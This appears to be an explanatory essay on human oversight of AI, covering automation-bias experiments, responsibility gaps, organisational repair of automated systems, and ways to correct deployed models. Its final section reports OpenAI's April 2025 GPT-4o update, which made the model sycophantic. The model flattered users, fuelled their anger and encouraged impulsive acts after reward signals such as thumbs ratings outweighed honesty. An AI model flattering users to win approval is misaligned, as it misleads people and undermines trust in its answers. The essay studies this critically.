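The tool alone was right about 91% of the time, so the clinicians and the tool together did better than either alone. This meets Gaube and colleagues' highest standard, synergy, even though automation bias was clearly present. However, the setting was favourable, because it was a laboratory test with no patients waiting and the clinicians could see how reliable each piece of advice was likely to be.

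*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a harsher experiment with a much worse result. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. A real product might make different mistakes.

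Both studies concern advice that doctors can see and question. An error may be harder to notice when the AI reports nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a study in which AI wrongly indicated that mammograms showed no cancer. The median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that automation bias can affect where people look, before they have anything to weigh against the AI's advice.

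### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, which is an error in a single case, discrimination can consist of many choices that each look reasonable. In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would prevent it. They published the experiment in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

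The researchers first asked 528 people to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. They trained models on the results to predict how well an applicant would do. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

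About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

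Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who worked without AI favoured women and Germans. Those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender bias, but their nationality bias remained.

Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, rather than automation bias. Although the professionals rejected much of the generic AI's advice, their choices still reflected its prejudice.

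Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data only partly support this. Personal preferences did influence people's choices, but about as much with the fair AI as with the generic AI or no AI.

Someone choosing between a male and a female applicant cannot easily tell whether she is discriminating, because preferring the man may be justified in that case. A pattern of discrimination appears only over many choices, so systemic oversight is needed to detect it. Taking more care over each decision may do little to replace that oversight.

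### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse, an argument that *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) sets out and extends. Such rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but policymakers have not examined that assumption and the evidence does not support it. A government agency can therefore adopt a flawed algorithm and justify it by pointing to the person who reviews its output, when it would otherwise have had to defend the algorithm itself. If the algorithm then harms people, the agency can avoid accountability and the overseer may take the blame.

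Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human without showing what the human achieves. The law can encourage this. If Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, an organisation can avoid it by adding a person to the process, even if that person doesn't improve the decisions.

Lawmakers continue to write such rules. In 2026 California passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which requires human involvement when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download*, a newsletter from the law firm Blank Rome. If an employer could comply by having a manager sign each dismissal, Green's objection would apply in full.

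Green had experimental evidence for his doubts. In 2019 he and Yiling Chen reported that giving people an algorithm's risk score could worsen the quality and fairness of their decisions, even though the people formally made them. The Joint Research Centre's experiment has since found a related effect among working professionals, whose choices shifted towards the biases of the generic AI.

Wilson and colleagues also rely on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI working together performed worse than the better of the two alone. They did worse on decision-making tasks but better on tasks that involved creating something. Working together also tended to hurt performance when the AI alone was better than the people, and to improve it otherwise.

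The meta-analysis compares the combination of person and AI with the better of the two alone, so it does not establish Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, an AI 90%, and the two together 85%. The combination is 5 points worse than the AI but 15 points better than the people, so a hospital that used to rely on people alone would be better off. The meta-analysis does undermine the idea that adding a person to a good AI will make it safer, though there are exceptions. In the knee-scan experiment, the tool was better than the average clinician, and the combination still did better than the tool.

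### Can better conditions make oversight work?

Supporters of human oversight accept much of this criticism. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They reply that oversight can work if an organisation designs it properly and pays for it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job well. Green's criticism is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. The AI Act's duties are closer to the four conditions, but it is unclear whether organisations can meet them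 in practice, because the evidence on training, time, authority and interfaces is mixed.

**Training** seems to help less than expertise in the task itself. Before the knee-scan experiment, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the tool's errors and told them not to rely on it completely. Wrong advice still misled them, but none of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that it had, and people struggle to correct for an influence they don't notice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, although they still got most of those cases wrong.

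Long experience with an AI system may even reduce an overseer's independence. Baum and Laux describe a doctor in intensive care who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she has come to see risk as the system represents it. She can still override its alerts, but she decides when to do so using a way of thinking she partly learned from it.

An overseer also needs enough **time** to check. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to be selective, for example by concentrating on borderline grades or learning where the AI tended to go wrong. This was a design workshop, so it shows how people experienced the work,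 not how many errors they caught.

*Check the box!*, a 2023 study of hiring, found that how thoroughly people verified an AI's advice affected the quality of their decisions. But fast work is not always careless. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians from outside sports medicine cut their time per scan from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds when they had the tool, and their accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5%. None of these studies varied the time limit alone, so they don't show how many files a caseworker can properly review in a day.

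People overseeing an AI need formal authority to override it, but they may not use that authority. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment always made the final choice. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are a small group, but their answers are consistent with what happened at the benefits office, where caseworkers always had the power to clear a flag and their managers counted closed files.

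Changes to the interface have produced the most measurable results, including a discouraging one on explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its predictions, their accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic AI influenced professionals even though they saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

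Hiding some of an AI's advice may work better than explaining it. Wang and colleagues identified the range of AI outputs in which the tool was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They estimated that withholding its diagnosis in that range would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. The estimate combines answers from the two rounds they had already run, so no clinician has used the redesigned tool. In practice, doctors might infer from the missing advice that a case is difficult.

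*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation study, found that suppressing poor predictions helped when people performed better than the AI, but showing every prediction was preferable when the AI outperformed them. A designer therefore needs to know how well the overseers perform without the system, and the benefits office has never measured this.

Short experiments may also overstate how well people catch a system's rare errors in daily use. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so attentive readers were often reminded to be careful. A good system in daily use might be wrong once in several hundred cases. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring, and Bauer argues that people's ability to oversee a system declines when the system is good.

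Researchers have tested few of the proposed remedies thoroughly. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of reviews in the field, found that the reviews generally recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked, though it noted that individual experiments exist. The reply to Green is therefore plausible but largely unproven outside the laboratory. The lack of evidence also strengthens Walter's (2023) proposal, in a policy brief on the AI Act, to rely on human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Under this proposal, the benefits office would have to produce evidence that its caseworkers catch false flags before it could count their review as a safeguard.

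## When people and an AI fail together, what has broken and who mends it?

Suppose the benefits office tested its caseworkers and found that they caught almost no false flags. It could blame the caseworkers, the managers who counted closed files, the form that made clearing a flag slow, or the decision to buy a fraud score at all. All of these could have contributed, and each would call for a different repair. Evidence can rule out false explanations, but the people in charge still have to choose which of the true ones to act on.

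### Locating the fault in an exam monitor

When Covid-19 moved teaching online in March 2020, many universities relied on remote proctoring software. The software monitors students through their own cameras during an exam and flags behaviour as possible cheating. Staff then decide whether the student cheated. In *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, Ananny (2022) describes his work on a University of Southern California task force that reviewed one such tool, Respondus Monitor, after reports that proctoring software treated students of colour differently.

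The task force confirmed that the tool had a higher error rate for dark-skinned students than for light-skinned ones. The vendor suggested that students of colour light their faces from the front and keep their heads still. It also promised a more accurate version, but would not let the university have the improvement independently verified.

Ananny traces the fault to several places besides the software. He does not spell out every repair in this table, but each follows from the diagnosis beside it:

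| Location of the fault | What went wrong | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model | The software detected dark-skinned faces less reliably | Train it on more data |
| Exam setting | The software expected quiet, still rooms, which poorer students may not have had | Provide suitable rooms |
| Review of flags | Staff might trust a flag without knowing about the bias | Teach staff how bias enters software |
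| Purchase | The university did not ask about unequal errors, and the vendor did not find or disclose them | Require test results before signing |
| Exam policy | Large classes depended on timed, supervised tests | Shrink classes or adopt an honour code |

In January 2021 the university accepted the task force's recommendation to stop using Respondus Monitor, mainly because the tool was unreliable. The university kept its large classes and its plagiarism detectors, and took no position on discriminatory machine learning in general. Ananny considers the decision too narrow, because a university that objects only to unreliability has no reason to refuse a tool that monitors every skin colour equally well.

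His account comes from a participant, and the task force found no evidence of harm or discrimination. A higher error rate in detecting faces does not show that staff wrongly accused more dark-skinned students. But when the vendor tells a student to shine a lamp on her face because of her skin colour, she may have a complaint even if nobody accuses her of cheating.

Ananny argues that people find it easier to enlarge a dataset or drop one feature than to question the institution that needed the software. That is a fair warning, but an easy repair can still be the right first step. The university could stop using the tool with one decision, while reducing class sizes would have taken years and a lot of money.

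Investigators can also test diagnoses against each other. If the model were the only problem, a version that detected all faces equally well would remove the unfairness, but if noisy homes also mattered, poorer students would still be flagged more often. The university could have checked this if the vendor had given it the data.

### Wrong information or a wrong inference

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) proposes a simpler division, between faulty information and faulty systems. In February 2026 an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Some commentators blamed the use of AI in targeting. A preliminary military investigation found that a database had mislabelled the school as a military facility, an error at least a decade old.

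Santoro argues that a person using the same database would have made the same mistake, so responsibility lies with those who maintained and verified the database. If a model draws a wrong conclusion from correct data, the people who designed, tested and approved the model should answer for the result. He recommends that investigators look for both kinds of fault, even after finding one.

That recommendation is sound, partly because it is hard to separate faulty information from a faulty system. Santoro's other example of faulty information is a sepsis model that missed about two-thirds of cases at a Michigan hospital. He blames the hospital's records, in which staff entered some values late or in fields the model could not read. But such entries are common in hospitals, and a model that cannot handle them is arguably a faulty system. Where the blame falls would determine whether the hospital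 or the developer pays for the repair.

### Accidents without a broken part

Sometimes an investigator finds no component that failed badly enough to explain the accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow claimed that in a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine to cause an accident, however careful people are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

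The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, explains that tight coupling favours a central authority that can stop a mishap from spreading, while complexity favours local staff who understand how the system works. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" are more hopeful, and point to groups such as aircraft carrier crews that run dangerous technology with few accidents.

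Perrow's theory suggests a repair that does not require knowing why a model went wrong. The benefits office's score is tightly coupled to people's rent, because a flag stops the payment at once. If the office wrote to the household and waited two weeks before stopping the payment, many false flags would do no damage.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control and rejects the idea that accidents are inevitable. Legislators, regulators, managers, operators and automatic controllers each impose limits on the level below and need feedback from it. Accidents happen when a necessary limit is missing, when nobody enforces it, or when a controller acts on a mistaken picture of what is happening.

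Leveson's method starts from the harm to be avoided, here an honest household losing its payment. An analyst then asks of each controller whether it:

- failed to take a necessary action;
- took an action that created the danger;
- acted too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stopped too soon or continued too long.

The caseworker confirms a false flag, which is an unsafe action. Leveson then asks why this seemed reasonable to the caseworker. She never learns which households won their appeals, so nothing contradicts her belief that the score is usually right. Her manager believes that closed files mean good work, because the office counts them but doesn't count wrongly stopped payments. The appeals body takes the right action, but a year late. Even if everyone is following instructions, the analysis still yields specific repairs, such as sending appeal results back to the caseworkers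 each month.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the study of disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to AI. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand, contrary to common belief, and that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They therefore want AI developers and users to communicate risks better, keep track of who is responsible for each requirement, and treat the organisation as part of the engineering problem.

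Perrow did not count every disaster as a normal accident, so he may be right about some cases and Kroll and colleagues about others. The remedy for a failure nobody could have foreseen is to simplify the system, add slack or give it up, but if people had warned of the failure, the remedy is to find out why the warnings had no effect. Hindsight makes the two kinds of failure harder to tell apart, because organisations receive many warnings that come to nothing, and the important one is easier to recognise afterwards. The benefits office seems to have had good warning, since its caseworkers cleared many flags in the first months.

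### Blaming nobody, or the nearest person

We usually blame people for harm only if they had some control over it and could have known it might happen. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn from experience undermine both conditions, because neither the maker nor the user can fully predict or control them. This leaves a responsibility gap, where harm has occurred but no person or body seems fully answerable for it.

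A gap in responsibility can also appear when the machine's behaviour is easy to explain. The software firm's engineer did not know that a flag would stop a payment automatically, the manager never saw the household's file, and the caseworker had a target to meet. Each has a partial excuse, and together these seem to excuse the whole harm.

The strongest reply is that deploying a system is itself a decision. An organisation may not be able to predict a particular error, but it can know that errors will occur and that nobody has prepared for them. On this view, most gaps in responsibility are avoidable failures to assign it in advance.

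When responsibility is unclear, organisations sometimes blame whoever was closest to the accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little power to prevent the failure.

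One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts dwelt on those mistakes and paid less attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then handed them control at a very difficult moment.

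An operator in a crumple zone may still deserve some blame. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer (power to intervene, knowledge, control over her own conduct, and motivation), which can also be used to judge roughly how much blame is fair. A caseworker who had an hour for each file and ignored clear evidence deserves more blame than one who had two minutes and was missing half the evidence.

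### Tracing a fault through suppliers

Diagnosis becomes harder when several companies supply parts of a system. Suppose the fraud score reads income records from a payroll company. One month, the payroll company starts leaving weeks without work blank, where it used to enter a zero. In the same month, the software firm updates its score to treat blanks as possible concealment. The share of honest households that the score flags depends on the combination:

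| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| **Old payroll records** | 5% | 5% |
| **New payroll records** | 5% | 9% |

Among 9,800 honest households, the two changes together raise false flags from 490 to 882. Yet each company can test its own change with the other's old version and truthfully report that the change did no damage.

Both changes were needed to produce the 392 extra flags, so each company caused all of them. Asking what would have happened otherwise therefore does not divide the blame. An investigator could split the responsibility equally, but the figures do not require it. They do show that the payroll company could fix the fault by restoring the zeros, or the software firm could fix it by ignoring blanks.

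The office can fill in this table only if it has kept samples of the old records and can still run the old score. Its contracts would have to guarantee access to the old score, because the firm may have withdrawn that version. At the University of Southern California, the task force did not know whether the vendor would even disclose the new version's error rate. Switching vendors might not have helped, because competing proctoring companies, as Ananny notes, often use the same datasets and models.

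### Do assemblages let companies escape blame?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that "many hands" make it difficult to hold anyone accountable for computer failures. When many people, models, datasets and organisations contribute to an outcome, a company can argue that the fault lay everywhere and that it owes nothing in particular. Amazon made this kind of argument after the American Civil Liberties Union tested its facial recognition and claimed that it was racist. The company replied that the testers had misused the system, partly by ignoring its recommended settings. Ananny points out that this reply diverts attention from who chose the default settings and whether Amazon should have sold a system with such uneven errors.

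Causing a harm is different from having a duty to deal with it, which answers the objection. A landlord may have to repair a gas leak no matter who damaged the pipe. In the payroll example, the office could have a duty to restore payments within two days, and the software firm a duty to test each update on current records. Neither duty depends on how anyone divides the blame for the 392 flags. The AI Act similarly gives separate duties to providers and deployers, and liability law can make one party pay for a harm that several caused.

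Looking at the people and the AI together can help regulators assign duties well, because a regulator who looked only at the model would miss the payroll company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* asks whether regulators place responsibilities on the right actors and intervene at the best points, which might be the data, the model, the application or the policies around it.

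The objection still has some force in practice. Someone has to assign duties before a failure and enforce them afterwards, and a large supplier may be able to write contracts that place most duties on its customers. If investigators described a complicated assemblage but named nobody who must act, they would confirm the critics' suspicion. Some philosophers also give the wider community a part in moral repair, but that does not remove a particular company's obligations.

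### Three studies of repair work

Three field studies published in 2025 followed people in public organisations as they tried to keep automated systems working.

In *Closing the Algorithmic Black Box*, Carillon studied a news recommender at RTBF, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Belgium. He worked there one or two days a week from May 2022 to June 2023 as an assistant to the head of data management. He attended meetings, collected about 900 pages of internal documents and recorded six hours of interviews.

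RTBF's recommender broke down four times. Two failures had simple causes, a missed software update and some lost code, and staff fixed each within days. The other two exposed a conflict between the editors and the data team. The editors had been sceptical of the project from the start and largely withdrew from it, so the data team built the recommender with little of their expertise. Soon after launch, it recommended stale articles, such as one about the launch of a Covid-19 app long after the pandemic had subsided. Months later, RTBF published articles about a journalist who had killed himself at its headquarters, and the recommender placed articles about workplace abuse beside them. Staff switched it off for a time.

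To address the first problem, the data team developed an algorithm to estimate how long an article would stay relevant, and set up a committee to bring the editors back. Staff from every team were supposed to label sample articles, but the support teams again did most of the work. After the second problem, they wrote rules to exclude sensitive topics and added a way to mark an article as unsuitable for recommendation. Carillon calls these repairs patching because they got the recommender running and protected its standing without settling whether it should have so much influence over the news.

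Whether this was patching depends on what one thinks the cause was. The recommender had ignored the age of articles, and a tool that estimates their useful life addresses that. It does not resolve the conflict with the editors, which Carillon considers the deeper cause. His position gave him unusual access to the data team, but much of his explanation for the editors' absence comes from the project's own staff.

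Alastalo and Lehto, in *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, studied a software robot in one of the Finnish counties that run public healthcare. The robot followed fixed rules and used no AI. Every Sunday it emailed staff who had left mistakes or gaps in patient records and asked them to correct the entries. The researchers observed more than 70 weekly meetings of the team responsible for the data between January 2022 and December 2024, and held 15 interviews.

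The robot sometimes stopped sending emails for weeks, and people sent them instead. These breakdowns were fairly easy to fix, but the lasting problems arose when the robot was working. The county interpreted data protection rules as barring the outside supplier's robot from handling patients' details, so its emails could not link to the faulty entry. Staff who could not find their mistakes asked colleagues for help, and one of those colleagues described the job as being the "robot's robot". Some temporary doctors had left before anyone found their errors, and nobody else was allowed to correct them. Budget cuts ended further development.

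The number of errors did not fall significantly. Alastalo and Lehto call the robot a "human-assisted technology" and use "friction" for persistent difficulties like these, which a repair cannot simply remove. Some friction was useful, because the missing link also protected patients' privacy. The study did not measure how many hours of work the robot saved or added, so it does not show the net effect on workload.

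Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala also describe a study by Minna Ruckenstein, who held workshops with physicians after a new healthcare data platform was introduced. The platform was supposed to repair healthcare by reorganising work and producing better data. Instead it disrupted the physicians' routines and left them with repetitive corrective tasks that felt pointless, took them away from patients and led to no meaningful improvement. Ruckenstein calls this a "darker" form of repair. Workshops are a good way to learn how doctors experience such work, but they can't show how much time it took or whether patients suffered.

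These are small studies of particular organisations, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. Drawing on earlier research, De Miguel Velázquez et al. (2026) note that workers often do extra work when AI does not function as intended. If staff send the robot's emails or correct a model's output by hand without telling their managers, the system appears to work, and the people who could fix the fault may not learn of it.

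### Who can call a system broken?

In the Finnish county, people at different levels described the robot differently. The data team joked about firing it. Senior managers had a better opinion of it, and one described its emails as more customised than they were. The team's supervisor thought it had met expectations quite well because it had drawn attention to record-keeping. The county kept the robot, partly because it had already paid for it.

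Editors at RTBF complained that the algorithm was "broken", and they had enough standing that their complaint led to three months of repair work. Students at the University of Southern California usually could not take the test if they refused remote proctoring, and the task force took up the question of race only after widespread press and social media reports. An essay from the Social Science Research Council argues that technical remedies often do not settle who may question a system or who must deal with the harm.

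Sellers also influence what counts as broken. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala describe research by Neves and colleagues on the websites of companies that sell AI for the care of older people. The companies portray carers and the people they care for as having the same shortcomings that their products promise to fix. A care home that accepts this description may buy a monitoring system when its main problem is a shortage of staff.

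Debate may also skip whether the product works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that policymakers and scholars turn too quickly to making them ethical. Models have improved greatly since then, but a capable model can still be useless for a particular job. A fraud score, for example, would be useless to an office that had no honest way to act on it.

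Calling a fault "drift" takes a further kind of authority. Drift is a departure from the norm used to approve a system, and the people who set that norm have the first say on whether the system has departed from it. If the benefits office approved the score for how much fraud it caught, a rise in false flags would not count as drift. A household that thinks the scheme was unjust from the start is not reporting drift either, so an office that investigates only drift would have no procedure for the household's complaint.

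The office could share this authority more widely at little expense by letting tenants' groups and caseworkers help set the norm, publishing it, and agreeing that a certain number of successful appeals will trigger an outside review. Managers would then no longer decide alone whether anything is wrong. Outsiders can be mistaken too, so a complaint should start an investigation but not determine its result.

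### Refusing to repair

Some breakdowns are best left alone, at least for a while. In *Autonomous Technology*, a book from the late 1970s, Langdon Winner argued that people should disconnect a technology, or leave it broken, to learn how they had come to depend on it and whether they wanted to continue. He called this "epistemological Luddism", after the Luddites, who broke machines to defend their livelihoods.

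The Finnish robot's breakdowns were a rough, accidental version of this experiment. Once, while the team's supervisor was on holiday, it stopped working and nobody noticed for weeks, which suggests that the county could have managed without it. Other times, staff asked where the emails had gone and colleagues sent them by hand, so the robot's absence caused some trouble. The county never used these interruptions to properly compare work with and without the robot. The University of Southern California went further, dropping Respondus Monitor and declining the vendor's promised update, but it did not use the occasion to reconsider supervised exams.

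The main argument against Winner's proposal is that any harm from the experiment falls on the people who depend on the system. If a hospital leaves a useful sepsis warning switched off, patients may die. Refusal also favours the earlier arrangement, which may have been worse. Winner's proposal is therefore most attractive where a pause is easy to reverse and people have another way to do the work.

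The benefits office could pause its score for three months, pay every household and have caseworkers review 500 randomly chosen files. If 2% of households are cheating, the caseworkers would find about ten of them. Among the households the score would have flagged, up to 160 cheating ones could go on collecting money, and up to 490 honest ones would keep their rent payments. The office could then compare the money lost to fraud with what it normally spends on reviews and appeals, and with the debts that wrongly flagged households run up, before deciding whether to buy a better score.

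## How is a deployed model corrected, and does the correction last?

If the benefits office decides to keep its fraud score, the software firm has to stop the score from counting irregular wages as a sign of concealment. The firm could return to an older version, add a rule that overrides the score for some households, or retrain the model. The quickest corrections tend to leave the fault in the model, and slower ones that change the model don't always remove it. Any of these corrections can fail at the next update, so the firm would have to keep testing for the old fault.

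### Six kinds of correction

A model's behaviour depends partly on its weights, the numbers set during training, and partly on the instructions and software around it. Developers can correct a model without new training by rolling back to an earlier version, changing its instructions or filtering its outputs, or they can change its weights through further training, editing or unlearning. The times in this table are rough and assume that someone has already found the fault.

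| Correction | What changes | Time needed | Main cost | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The whole model, which an earlier version replaces | Hours to a day | Keeping the old version ready to run | Improvements made since then |
| New instructions | The text a language model receives before each conversation | Minutes to hours | Testing the new wording | Answers to unrelated requests |
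| Output filter | Software that checks requests or answers | Hours if it exists, weeks if not | A check on every request | Legitimate uses that it blocks by mistake |
| Further training | Many or all of the weights | Days to weeks | Examples, computing time and new tests | Abilities that the new examples don't cover |
| Editing | A few chosen weights | Minutes per fact, plus testing | Specialist work on the weights | Related facts, and general ability after many edits |
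| Unlearning | The weights, to remove particular knowledge or behaviour | Days to weeks | Much the same as further training | Knowledge close to what the model should lose |

New instructions usually go into the system prompt, text that the chatbot's operator writes and users normally don't see. The operator can change these instructions quickly, but they are only one influence on an answer, and the model's training may work against them.

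Making a filter stricter blocks more abusive requests but also more legitimate ones, so both strict and permissive filters harm some people. Suppose an image tool receives a million requests a day, of which 1% are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would let through 500 abusive requests a day and block 19,800 legitimate ones.

In further training, engineers give the model examples of good answers or score the answers it produces, then adjust the weights to make better answers more likely. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so adjusting them to improve one ability can weaken another.

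Editing aims for a smaller change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats one layer of a language model as a kind of lookup table. The layer multiplies a list of numbers *k*, which represents a subject, by a matrix of weights *W*. The result, *v*, represents what the model associates with that subject. To correct a fact, the editor finds a new result *v*\* that leads to the right answer, then calculates a small change to *W* that makes *Wk* = *v*\* and alters the results for other subjects as little as possible. After an edit, a model might correctly name an agency's new director but still give the old director's biography when someone asks about the agency's leadership.

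Unlearning usually reverses training for selected material. Training reduces the loss *L*, which measures how badly the model predicts its examples. A simple unlearning method minimises *L*(keep) − *λL*(forget), so the model gets worse at the material it should forget while staying good at the rest. A larger *λ* makes the model forget more but also does more damage to its performance on other material. The surest way to remove the influence of data is to train a new model without it, which can take as much computation as training the original.

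### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI corrected an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, first by giving the model new instructions and then by rolling the update back. The update had made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

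OpenAI updates a model by training it on ideal answers, then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

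Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Suppose another new signal gives the same scores as the ratings and also counts for 20%. If it were the only addition, the honest answer would still win. With both added, the main signal's share falls to 60% and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

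The update passed most of its checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, but this model flattered people who weren't trying to misuse it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of people using the old one. The small group seemed to like the new version.

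Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model, felt that the behaviour of an updated GPT-4o was slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the launch process. With favourable numbers and only vague unease from testers, managers launched the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

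The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Although OpenAI still had the old model and fully controlled its own service, the rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

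The main advantage of rolling the update back was that OpenAI could do it before understanding the cause. On 29 April OpenAI mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second account days later, it blamed several interacting changes and called this an early assessment. Neither account includes an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

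OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to:

- treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a troubling personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the numbers look good;
- give more weight to testers' impressions;
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- let volunteers try some updates before release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

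Most of these promises concern OpenAI's internal decisions, which outsiders can't easily check.

### Preparing for a correction

Before a release, developers run regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of cases to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. They need to compare the old and new versions case by case, because totals can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old fraud score classifies 950 of 1,000 past cases correctly and the new one 960. The new score could have corrected 40 old mistakes and made 30 new ones. If most of those 30 households live on irregular wages, the firm has made the original fault worse while improving the average. Because a language model's answers vary, developers also need to ask it each question several times.

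OpenAI could have rerun all its tests on the April update and found nothing wrong, because none of them was designed to detect sycophancy. Adding such a test after the rollback makes it harder for the same fault to return unnoticed.

A staged release limits the damage from problems that tests miss. The developer might give an update to 1% of users, wait, extend it to 10%, and stop if a problem appears. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update, so a 1% stage would have reached about 5 million people. But the A/B test had already served as an early stage, and the users in it liked the model. Stages help only when the developer measures the right thing and waits long enough for the harm to appear. They also have to be large enough, since a harm that affects one user in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a group of 1,000.

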